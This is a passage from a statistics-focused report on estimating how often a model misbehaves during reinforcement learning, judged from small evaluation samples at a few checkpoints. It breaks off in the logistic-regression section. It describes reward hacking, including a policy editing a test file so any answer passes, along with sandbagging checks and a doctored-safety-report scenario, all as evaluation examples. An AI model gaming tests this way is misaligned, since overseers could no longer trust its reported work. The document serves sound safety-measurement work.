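# Estimating how often a model misbehaves during reinforcement learning from small samples at a few checkpoints

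## What is being estimated, and why a few samples say little

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the model has learned to imitate text, to improve performance in mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools. It can also make unwanted behaviour more common, such as cheating on a test or keeping quiet about a danger. Developers would like to know how often such behaviour occurs throughout training, but they usually have to infer it from a few hundred test cases at a handful of points in training.

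### How training changes the model

The *policy* is the model in training, which assigns a probability to each possible output. A *rollout* is one sampled attempt by the policy at one prompt or task. Sampling is random, so two rollouts on the same prompt can differ.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment that shows how a model can misbehave. The policy's task is to combine some given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives two program files, one for its answer and one that tests the answer. The reward depends on whether the test passes, but the policy can also edit the test file so that it accepts any answer. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

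Training proceeds in steps. Under GRPO, the algorithm that Khalifa and colleagues used, the training program picks a batch of prompts at each step and samples a group of rollouts for each prompt. It then compares every reward with the others in its group. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, a study of when reward hacking takes over a training run, write the resulting signal for a rollout with reward $q$ as

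$$a = \frac{q - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group (a small floor on $\sigma$ prevents division by zero). The optimiser makes rollouts with a positive $a$ more probable and those with a negative $a$ less so. If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, $a$ is zero for each of them and the group has no effect. The next step then samples from the slightly altered policy. A *run* is one complete training from start to finish, often hundreds or thousands of such steps.

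A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the policy at one training step. Saving one takes little work compared with testing it for unwanted behaviour. To test it, someone has to load the copy onto hardware, run it through scenarios that training does not contain, and have a *judge* (a program, a model or a person) decide whether each rollout shows the behaviour. Company safety policies set times for evaluation, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. However, the LessWrong forum post *we need 3rd party training run assessments* describes the current practice as testing the final checkpoint.

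Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used comparatively large samples in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents, and ran each of three oversight scenarios 30 times at each of ten checkpoints between steps 50 and 200. Practical constraints still affected one scenario. The step-150 checkpoint played the bad colleagues, but it was no longer available when the team tested the last three checkpoints, so each of those played the colleagues itself.

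### The true rate

The quantity of interest is the probability that a rollout from a given checkpoint, on a prompt from a stated distribution, shows the behaviour. For the checkpoint at step $t$ this *true rate* is

$$p_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,J(x,y)\,]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi_t$ is the policy at step $t$, and $J$ is the judge's verdict, 1 if the rollout $y$ shows the behaviour and 0 if not. The inner average is over rollouts sampled from the policy on one fixed prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this average the prompt's *elicitation probability* in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The outer average is over prompts, so the true rate is the mean elicitation probability across $D$.

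A checkpoint has no single hacking rate, because changing any of the ingredients changes the number. One of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained hacked 96.3% of the number puzzles when it always took its most probable next token, and 85.0% when it sampled at the ordinary temperature of 1. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems from outside its training, the rate was 38%, measured with a different judge and counting only solutions that passed the visible tests. The choice of $D$ is perhaps the easiest to get wrong, because a low rate on one distribution doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

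Nobody observes $p_t$ directly. What an evaluation yields is a *measured point*, the number of flagged rollouts together with the number tested.

### Training rollouts and held-out evaluations

Samples can be scarce even though training produces rollouts in bulk. Deng and colleagues recorded more than 19.3 million rollouts over some 75,000 training steps, or roughly 250 per step, and used a program to classify each one. This let them follow the hacking rate step by step. Zarov and colleagues audited between 10,000 and 100,000 training sessions every one to three days, but they ran each of their safety scenarios 300 times in total.

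Training rollouts contain only responses to training prompts. They are the right data for estimating how often the policy cheats on its coding exercises, but they give no direct estimate of how often it would sign a doctored safety report, because no training task involves signing one. A held-out evaluation uses the prompts of interest, which the policy has not trained on, but it provides fewer samples.

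The mix of tasks in training data also changes during the run. Zarov and colleagues sampled their 147 environments according to how fast the policy was currently learning in each, and added some environments partway through. The raw fraction of suspicious sessions can therefore rise because the mix has shifted towards easily cheated tasks, even if the policy's behaviour on each task is unchanged. In their system, a rollout in progress when the policy is updated also continues under the new policy, so it can't be assigned to a single step. Both problems are manageable (an analyst can compute rates separately for each environment), but a held-out evaluation of a saved checkpoint avoids them.

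### An example with five checkpoints

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A developer trains a policy for 1,000 steps and saves five checkpoints. An evaluator tests each checkpoint on 200 different prompts, drawn at random from one stated distribution, with one rollout per prompt. A judge flags the rollouts that show the unwanted behaviour.

| Training step | Rollouts tested | Flagged | Observed fraction |
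|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| 250 | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| 500 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 750 | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 6 | 3% |

It is tempting to read this as a story: good behaviour at first, a blip at step 500, a recovery, then trouble. Most of the story is noise. Suppose that the true rate at some checkpoint is 0.5%, one rollout in 200. Each rollout then escapes the behaviour with probability 0.995, and all 200 escape it with probability

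$$0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$$

So the evaluator sees no cases about 37% of the time and exactly one case about 37% of the time. Because the two results are equally likely, the apparent recovery between steps 500 and 750 is no evidence of any change. Even at a rate of 1%, the evaluator would see no cases 13% of the time.

Pooling the five checkpoints gives a larger sample, with 7 cases in 1,000 rollouts, but the pooled rate of 0.7% doesn't estimate the rate at any single checkpoint. It estimates an average of five different true rates, weighted only by which checkpoints the developer happened to save and test. Leaving out step 0 changes the pooled rate to 7 in 800, or almost 0.9%, although no policy has changed. The counts also don't look like draws from one constant rate, because at 0.7% a batch of 200 would contain six or more cases only about three times in a thousand.

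Anthropic's system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes pooling of this kind. The company checked for deliberate underperformance in 1,000 transcripts drawn at random from a mixture that included two partially trained snapshots and the final one. That is a reasonable way to look for any sign of the behaviour, but a rate computed from the mixture would not be the final model's rate.

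### Three kinds of uncertainty

The zeros in the table illustrate *sampling noise at one checkpoint*, which is severe in small tests and shrinks with more rollouts. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, mentions a 36-sample evaluation whose ordering changed when Verma expanded it to 500 samples.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this noise into prediction noise (the model answers the same question differently on another try) and data noise (another draw of questions would have been easier or harder). Two imaginary checkpoints, both with a true rate of 0.5%, illustrate the difference for rare behaviour. At the first, every prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.5%. At the second, one prompt in 200 elicits the behaviour every time and the rest never do. A single test on 200 random prompts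 cannot distinguish them. If the test is repeated on the *same* 200 prompts, the count varies at the first checkpoint but stays fixed at the second, at zero if the sample happened to miss the bad prompts. An evaluator who keeps one prompt set for the whole run could then plot a flat line at zero and mistake its steadiness for precision. Wang makes the same objection to training curves in general, because they reuse the same questions and so their fluctuations show only prediction noise.

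*Ignorance between checkpoints* is a separate source of uncertainty, and extra rollouts at the saved steps don't reduce it. In the example, the six cases at step 1,000 are consistent with either a slow climb since step 750 or a jump at step 990. The rate might also have risen and fallen again between steps 500 and 750.

Rates can change sharply between checkpoints. In one scenario run by Zarov and colleagues, engineers find that a safety report has been doctored. The share who alerted the regulator was 68% at step 50, 36–38% at steps 165 to 170, and 68% again by step 190. If the team had tested only at steps 50 and 190, a line between the two points would have been level and wrong by about 30 percentage points at step 170. In another scenario, every run at step 50 produced at least one complaint to an independent inspector, but at step 100 at most 7% of runs did. The fall could have happened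 anywhere in those fifty steps. A line drawn across such a gap is an *interpolated trend*, which assigns rates to steps where nobody measured them.

Another source of uncertainty is *variation between runs*. If a model is trained again with the same settings but a different random seed, the behaviour may appear earlier, later or not at all. This is why Deng and colleagues predict a spread of times for its *onset* instead of a single time. Onset is the first step at which the rate passes a stated threshold, which they set at one half. A few repeats can understate the variation. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used 20 seeds per environment and found two environments where the uncertainty interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 did not. A developer deciding whether to release one particular model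 needs only that model's rate, so other runs don't matter. But if the developer plans to use the same training recipe again, a single run is a sample of one, however many rollouts it contains.

### Why a small rate matters

A true misbehavior rate of 0.5% can produce many cases in deployment, since it amounts to 5,000 per million queries. Jones and colleagues contrast evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day.

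A further reason is that misbehaviour during training can make later misbehaviour more frequent. If the 0.5% rate also holds on the training prompts, a step with 32 prompts and 16 rollouts for each (512 rollouts in all) has about a 92% chance of containing at least one case. An evaluator who samples 200 rollouts at a saved checkpoint could easily miss a behaviour that occurs in nearly every training step.

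How the rate of a behaviour changes next depends on the reward. If a hack earns reward 1 and the other 15 rollouts in its group of 16 earn 0, the formula above gives the hack $a = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$ and each of the others about −0.26. In a group where half the rollouts succeed, each success gets only $a = 1$. Training therefore reinforces a rare success on a hard prompt unusually strongly. The success becomes a little more probable, so it appears more often in later groups and is reinforced again. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a secretly rewarded word went from 0.16% of outputs to 47.7% in 100 steps. The effect is weaker where honest solutions earn the same reward, because the hack's reward is then closer to its group's average. Behaviour that earns no reward is not directly reinforced in this way, though its rate may still drift as a side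 effect of other changes.

Evaluators estimate the rate in four ways, each of which relies on an assumption. The first is to count the cases at each checkpoint separately and report an upper bound on the rate. This assumes that the rollouts are independent random draws from the stated prompt distribution. The second is to fit one trend through all the checkpoints, so that data from each one informs the estimates at the others. This assumes that the rate follows a curve of the chosen shape between and across the measured steps. The third is to sample from a *proposal distribution*, a substitute source chosen to produce the behaviour more often, and then reweight each case by how probable it was under the original source. This assumes that the proposal covers all the important ways the policy fails. The fourth is to score how close each prompt or rollout comes to failure, for example by its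 elicitation probability, and extrapolate to failures that have not yet occurred. This assumes that the pattern among the highest scores continues beyond them.

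## Counting at each checkpoint and reporting a bound

The most direct method estimates the rate of misbehavior at each checkpoint from that checkpoint's rollouts alone. The evaluator counts the flagged rollouts, divides by the number tested, and reports the result with an interval of rates that could plausibly have produced that count.

The method's main advantage is that it assumes nothing about how the rate changes during training. A smooth curve could easily flatten a dip like the one in Zarov and colleagues' doctored-report scenario, whereas a separate count at step 170 shows it. The method does need independent random draws, but the evaluator can ensure that by choosing the prompts at random, while nobody can make the rate follow a chosen curve. Publishing the counts also lets anyone fit a trend or run other analyses later.

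### The error in an observed fraction

Suppose that a checkpoint has true rate $p$ and that the judge flags $X$ of $n$ rollouts. A single rollout counts as 1 with probability $p$ and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. The variances of independent draws add up, which gives $X$ a variance of $np(1-p)$. Dividing $X$ by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$, so the observed fraction $\hat p = X/n$ has variance

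$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The square root of this is the standard error. At a true rate of 0.5% and 200 rollouts it is about half a percentage point, which looks small until one compares it with the rate itself. The relative error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

for small $p$. The product $np$ is the expected number of cases. With one expected case, the standard error is as large as the rate. A relative error of 10% takes 100 expected cases, or 20,000 rollouts at a rate of 0.5%. For this reason *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues for setting the margin of error in proportion to the rate. A margin of one percentage point is tight around 30% and useless around 0.5%.

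### Why the textbook interval fails at zero

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger imaginary population of questions. He recommends that developers report the number of questions and a standard error with every score. For yes-or-no outcomes, his 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

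Statisticians call this the Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a normal curve. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples, and its *coverage* is the share of samples in which it actually does.

If the judge flags nothing, $\hat p$ and its standard error are both 0. A result of 0 in 200 then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the evaluator had proved that the behaviour never occurs. A result of 1 in 200 gives an interval from −0.5% to 1.5%, although a rate can't be negative.

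Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using the method for small evaluations. They simulated 80,000 datasets of 3 to 100 questions, with true success rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%, and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained it 92.5% of the time.

That shortfall is mild because few of the simulated rates were close to zero. It is much larger for rare behaviour. At a true rate of 0.5%, 37% of 200-rollout tests contain no cases, and each of those tests produces a zero-width interval that excludes the true rate. Overall coverage is then about 63%.

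Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations, so the two papers disagree less than the title of the second implies. But a large sample doesn't help if the behaviour is rare enough. A test of 2,000 rollouts at a true rate of 0.05% also has one expected case, and finds none just as often. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data, doesn't help either, because resampling 200 zeros only produces more zeros.

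### Intervals that work near zero

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but uses it differently. It includes every candidate rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed fraction, where the standard error is the one that $p$ itself would imply. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives, with $z = 1.96$,

$$\frac{X + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

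When $X = 0$, this runs from 0 to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, so it has a positive width.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count of $X$ or fewer has a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which a count of $X$ or more has that probability. This construction guarantees coverage of at least 95% for every sample size and true rate.

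The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, so it starts from a distribution of belief about the rate and updates it with the data. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) gives the starting distribution as Beta(½, ½), which has most of its weight near 0 and 1. After the test, the distribution becomes Beta($X$+½, $n-X$+½). The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution, with the lower limit set to zero if there were no cases. The Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval.

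These are the 95% intervals for the counts in the five-checkpoint example:

| Flagged out of 200 | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% | 0% to 1.2% |
| 1 | −0.5% to 1.5% | 0.09% to 2.8% | 0.01% to 2.8% | 0.05% to 2.3% |
| 6 | 0.6% to 5.4% | 1.4% to 6.4% | 1.1% to 6.4% | 1.3% to 6.1% |

All of them take the judge's verdicts as correct.

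In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared these methods and several others while building evalstats, a software package for analysing small AI evaluations. He simulated tests with at most 100 items and true rates between 2% and 98%. He summarised each method's performance with the interval score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty whenever it misses the true rate, so lower is better.

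| Interval | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 0.239 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.244 |
| Bayesian, independent items | 94.9% | 81.0% | 0.245 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.248 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 0.436 |
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.441 |

The top four did much better than the rest, but the order among them is less certain. On samples from real benchmarks, the Bayesian interval and Wilson's were practically tied for first place, ahead of Jeffreys. Arawjo made Wilson the default in the package, partly because he preferred a non-Bayesian method.

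The lowest rate in those simulations was 2%, so none of this directly settles which interval to use for a rate of 0.5%. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) covers samples of up to 1,000 but no rates below 1%. Coverage at any single rate is easy to calculate, though. At a rate of 0.5% with 200 rollouts, it is 92% for Wilson and 98% for both Jeffreys and Clopper-Pearson.

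The direction of the errors also matters. In that calculation, Wilson misses only when the judge flags three or more rollouts and the *lower* limit ends up above the true rate. A claim that a behaviour is rare needs a reliable upper limit, and *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* found Wilson's upper limit slightly cautious for small rates. Jeffreys is less safe on that side. Its upper limit for 0 in 200 is 1.2%, but a checkpoint with a true rate of 1.3% would produce no cases in 200 rollouts about 7% of the time. The interval is supposed to miss in that direction only 2.5% of the time.

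Clopper-Pearson is therefore probably the best choice for an upper bound on rare behaviour. Its guarantee holds at every rate, not just those somebody has simulated. Statisticians often criticise it for being too wide, as *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* notes, but with no cases in 200 samples its interval is slightly narrower than Wilson's.

*Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) shortens the Clopper-Pearson interval by using a prior belief that the rate is close to 0 or 1. The shorter interval had better coverage than the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals when that belief was right, but could have poor coverage when it was wrong. The belief is hard to justify late in a training run, given how quickly the rewarded word spread in Prime Intellect's experiment.

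### The rule of three and the sample it takes to rule out a rate

When a checkpoint produces no cases, only the upper limit is of interest, and the evaluator can put the whole 5% error allowance on that side. The bound is then the rate at which a clean test would have a probability of exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00$. Since $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$,

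$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. For 0 in 200 it gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1.5% (the exact value is 1.49%). The table's bound is higher, at 1.8%, because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance that the upper bound falls below the true rate, instead of 5%. Zarov and colleagues' 30 runs per scenario at each checkpoint would give a bound of about 10% for any behaviour that never appeared.

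The bound means that any rate above 1.5% would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate is 1.5%, or that the rate has a 95% probability of being lower. Assigning a probability to the rate requires a prior, and with so little data the choice of prior matters a lot. A uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand, gives a 95% bound of 1.48%, almost the same as the exact method, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.95%.

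Turning the formula around gives the sample needed to rule out a rate, $n \approx 3/p$. The exact numbers are:

| Rate to rule out | Rollouts at one checkpoint, none flagged | Total for five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,495 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,975 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 149,780 |

These minimums apply only if the judge flags nothing. A single case raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two cases to about $6.3/n$. Even a checkpoint well below the limit can fail. If the true rate is 0.1%, 299 rollouts have a 26% chance of containing at least one case, and the evaluator then can't rule out a rate of 1%. It is safer to plan a larger sample and decide beforehand how many cases are acceptable. Adding rollouts until the bound looks good enough would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

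The 95% confidence also applies to each checkpoint separately. Five independent bounds, each with a 5% chance of being too low, could all be right as little as 77% of the time. To be 95% confident in all five together, the evaluator needs a higher bound at each checkpoint, about $4.6/n$ for a clean test. With 200 rollouts, that is 2.3% instead of 1.5%.

### Comparing two checkpoints

The example has no cases in 200 at step 0 and six in 200 at step 1,000. Fisher's exact test asks how surprising that split would be if both checkpoints had the same rate. In that case the six flagged rollouts would be a random selection from the 400, and the probability of all six coming from step 1,000 would be

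$$\frac{200}{400}\cdot\frac{199}{399}\cdot\frac{198}{398}\cdot\frac{197}{397}\cdot\frac{196}{396}\cdot\frac{195}{395} \approx 0.015$$

The opposite split would be equally unlikely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.03. With five cases instead of six it would be 0.06, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The test is also weak, because if the true rate had risen from zero to 3%, the judge would flag six or more rollouts only about 56% of the time.

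Bowyer and colleagues found Fisher's test too cautious in small samples and recommend a Bayesian comparison. This starts with a uniform prior for each rate, updates both priors with the data, draws many values from the two resulting distributions, and counts how often one exceeds the other. In the example, this gives a 99.3% probability that the rate is higher at step 1,000.

Smaller changes require far more data. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference $\delta$ between two models. With different prompts for each checkpoint, a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, it becomes

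$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a doubling of the misbehavior rate from 0.5% to 1% takes about 4,700 rollouts at each checkpoint. Detecting a doubling from 0.05% to 0.1% takes about 47,000.

The p-value of 0.03 also assumes that the evaluator planned this one comparison. Five checkpoints form ten pairs, so an evaluator who tests three behaviours has 30 comparisons to choose from. A simple correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons. Comparing step 0 with each of the four later checkpoints raises 0.03 to 0.12, and comparing all ten pairs raises it to 0.30. Arawjo recommends the similar but slightly less strict Šidák correction for intervals on several differences at once.

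The same data are good evidence that the rate changed at some point in the run, but much weaker evidence for a difference between any particular pair of checkpoints. If the rate had been constant, the seven flagged rollouts would be a random selection from the 1,000, and the probability of at least six coming from step 1,000 would be about 0.0004. Multiplying by five, because any of the checkpoints might have stood out, gives 0.002.

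So far the calculations have assumed different prompts at each checkpoint. If the evaluator reuses the same prompts, the results come in pairs, and Miller advises analysing the difference on each prompt. The variance of the estimated change then falls by

$$\frac{2\operatorname{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n}$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are a prompt's elicitation probabilities at the two checkpoints. The gain is large if the same prompts cause trouble at both. Say that ten prompts fail at both checkpoints and six more fail only at the later one. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, compares 10 in 200 with 16 in 200 and gives a p-value of about 0.3. A paired test ignores the ten prompts that didn't change. It asks how often six changes would all go in the same direction by chance, and the two-sided answer is $2 \times (1/2)^6 \approx 0.03$.

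Pairing makes little difference when one checkpoint has no cases, as in the main example, because there are no shared failures to cancel out. The exact paired test also gives a p-value of 0.03. Arawjo recommends McNemar's test with a "mid-p" adjustment, which makes the test less cautious and gives 0.016. To estimate the size of the change, he recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one to the number of prompts that changed in each direction before applying a normal approximation. The resulting interval for the increase is 0.3 to 5.7 percentage points. After a Šidák correction for four comparisons, the interval includes zero.

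However, a fixed set can miss the same prompts that elicit misbehavior at every checkpoint. Reusing prompts therefore suits evaluations whose main goal is to detect change, while fresh prompts are better for estimating the rate across the whole run.

### Several rollouts on the same prompt

Prompts take work to write, so evaluators often sample several rollouts from each. This increases the number of rollouts faster than it increases the information. If there are $m$ prompts with $K$ rollouts each, Miller's analysis splits the variance of the observed fraction into two parts:

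$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{m}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ measures how much the elicitation probability differs between prompts, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average variance between rollouts on one prompt. Only the second part shrinks as $K$ grows. For yes-or-no outcomes the two add up to $p(1-p)$. Writing $\rho$ for the share that comes from differences between prompts turns the formula into

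$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{mK}\,\bigl[1+\rho(K-1)\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which survey statisticians developed for samples of people from the same neighbourhoods. Dividing the number of rollouts by it gives the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mK}{1+\rho(K-1)}$$

Suppose 200 rollouts, ten from each of 20 prompts, include none that are flagged. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the effective sample size is 105 and the upper bound rises from 1.5% to 2.8%. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 36 and the bound is about 8%. If each prompt either always or never elicits the behaviour, $\rho$ is 1, the effective sample size is 20, and the bound is 14%. Using 200 different prompts with one rollout each keeps the effective sample size at 200, whatever the value of $\rho$.

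The same thing happens when prompts come in groups, such as 200 scenarios written by varying ten templates. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested what happens if analysts ignore the problem, using simulated groups of 5 to 50 people who each contributed about 30 texts. The true success rate was 90% and $\rho$ was about 0.11. An interval that treated all the texts as independent contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. Using the effective sample size in place of $n$ in the Wilson formula, and also correcting for the small number of people, brought coverage close to 95%. The simulations didn't include rare outcomes, so they don't establish that the same corrections work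 at a rate of 0.5%.

When a test finds no cases, there is no variation between prompts to measure, so the data contain no information about $\rho$, and Miller's standard error for grouped questions is zero, just like the Wald one. The evaluator can use a value of $\rho$ from a similar behaviour that does occur. A more cautious option is to apply the rule of three to the number of prompts instead of the number of rollouts. That bound is valid for any $\rho$, because a prompt is never more likely to produce no cases in ten attempts than in one.

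### The cost of separate counts

The main objection to counting is that it requires too many rollouts. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% at five checkpoints takes 150,000 clean rollouts for a single behaviour. That may be feasible for short answers that a program can judge, but not for tasks in which agents work for hours. With the 200 rollouts that a developer can manage, the bound of 1.5% still allows for 15,000 cases per million queries. Someone deciding whether to continue training could reasonably find such a bound too loose to be useful.

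A developer who only needs to decide about the final model can run all 1,000 rollouts on that checkpoint. This lowers the upper bound to 0.3% if no misbehavior is observed, but leaves the earlier checkpoints unmeasured. A wide interval is correct for a small sample, because a checkpoint that never misbehaves and one that misbehaves in 1% of rollouts can both produce 0 in 200, and would then get the same interval under any method. Narrowing the interval requires either more rollouts or an additional assumption, such as a smooth trend between checkpoints. An evaluator who adds the assumption still needs the separate counts to check it.

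## Fitting one trend through all the checkpoints

Separate counts estimate the rate at step 760 without using the test at step 750, although the two policies are only ten small updates apart. GRPO and the related algorithm PPO clip their objective to keep each new policy close to the last one. If two policies have almost the same rate, rollouts from one are almost as informative about the other as its own rollouts, and pooling them does no harm. In the example, the evaluator has 1,000 rollouts, but each separate interval uses only 200.

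How well this argument applies depends on how fast the rate can change. In *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a result about success rates during training, assuming that a rate changes by at most $\delta$ per step. The true rate at step 875 would then be within $125\delta$ of the true rates at steps 750 and 1,000. If we knew the rate at one of those two steps, $\delta$ would have to be at most 0.008 percentage points for us to estimate the rate at step 875 to within one point. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the rate of the rewarded word changed by about half a point per step on average, which adds up to almost 60 points over 125 steps.

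Every method of pooling therefore restricts how the rate may change, and the methods differ in what they restrict.

### Averaging neighbouring checkpoints

A moving average replaces each observed fraction with the mean of the fractions in a window around it. It assumes only that the rate is roughly constant within the window, or that rises and falls on either side cancel out. If the window $W$ around step $t$ contains $k$ checkpoints with $n$ rollouts each, the expected squared error of the average is

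$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s\in W}p_s-p_t\Bigr)^2+\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{s\in W}\frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{n}$$

The first term is the squared *bias*, the error that remains no matter how many rollouts the evaluator runs. The second is the variance, which falls roughly as $1/k$. Widening the window reduces the variance and usually increases the bias.

Suppose the true rates at steps 750 and 1,000 are 0.6% and 2.7%. An estimate of the step-1,000 rate from 200 rollouts at that step has a standard error of 1.15 points. Averaging the estimates from the two checkpoints, with 200 rollouts each, reduces the standard error to 0.64 points but introduces a bias of about −1.05 points. The typical total error is then 1.23 points, slightly worse than without averaging. With 50 rollouts per checkpoint, the typical error is 1.65 points with averaging and 2.3 without. Averaging reduces the error when there are fewer than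 about 165 rollouts per checkpoint.

Averaging neighboring checkpoints works worst at the last checkpoint. In the middle of a run, the errors from a steady climb cancel, because the earlier checkpoint's rate is as much too low as the later one's is too high. The last checkpoint has only earlier neighbors, so if the rate is climbing, the average is too low. In the example, the average of the last two checkpoints is 6 in 400, or 1.5%, which is half the fraction observed for the model that the developer may be about to release.

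Averaging does work when the model is hardly changing. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) averaged benchmark scores over the final checkpoints of language models in pretraining, the imitation stage before reinforcement learning, to test whether the ranking of two small models predicts the ranking of two large ones. On an average of 30 tasks, averaging over checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3%. It also reduced the error in extrapolating a larger model's performance on 20 of the 30 tasks. These late pretraining checkpoints are close to the best case for averaging, and the scores measured how much probability the models assigned to the correct answers, a continuous quantity rather than a count of rare events.

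Another version gives old results less weight instead of discarding them. Qu and colleagues use it to predict which training prompts the policy will solve about half the time, since the policy learns most from those. They keep a Beta distribution over each prompt's success rate, and at each step they multiply the accumulated counts by a factor $\lambda$ below 1 before adding the new ones. *ReSkill* (2026) discounts old evidence in the same way and describes the effect as a smaller effective sample size. If each checkpoint in the example counted half as much as the next one, the estimate at step 1,000 would be 6.25 weighted cases in 387.5 weighted rollouts, or 1.6%.

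The proof by Qu and colleagues bounds the error $\epsilon_t$ of such an estimate by

$$\epsilon_t<\lambda(\epsilon_{t-1}+\delta)+\frac{1-\lambda}{2}+\eta$$

where $\eta$ allows for sampling noise. Applied step after step, however, this bound settles at $\tfrac12+(\lambda\delta+\eta)/(1-\lambda)$, which is always more than one half. Someone who guessed 50% every time would never be further off than that. The better evidence for the method is empirical. Its predictions had a rank correlation above 0.5 with the observed success rates, which is enough for putting prompts in order of difficulty but doesn't show that the estimated rates were right.

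### Assuming that the rate never falls

An *isotonic* fit finds the best-fitting sequence of rates that never decreases. It works by pooling neighbouring checkpoints when the rate falls from one to the next. In the example, the rate falls from 0.5% at step 500 to 0% at step 750, so the fit pools the two into 1 case in 400. The fitted rates are 0%, 0%, 0.25%, 0.25% and 3%. The rate at step 875 could be anything from 0.25% to 3%, since the sequence would still never decrease.

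Assuming that the rate never fell gives the early checkpoints a tighter upper bound, even without fitting a curve. Every rollout up to step 750 then had at least the step-0 chance of misbehaving. One of those 800 rollouts misbehaved, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.6% for step 0, compared with 1.5% from the 200 step-0 rollouts alone. The 0.6% bound is valid only if the evaluator chose the range of steps in advance. The same reasoning can't lower the upper bound at step 1,000, because there are no later checkpoints.

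The method fails whenever behaviour improves for a while. Given enough checkpoints, it would fit a level line through the dip and recovery in Zarov and colleagues' doctored-report scenario.

### Logistic regression on the training step

Logistic regression assumes a particular curve. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the model makes their logarithm a straight line in the training step:

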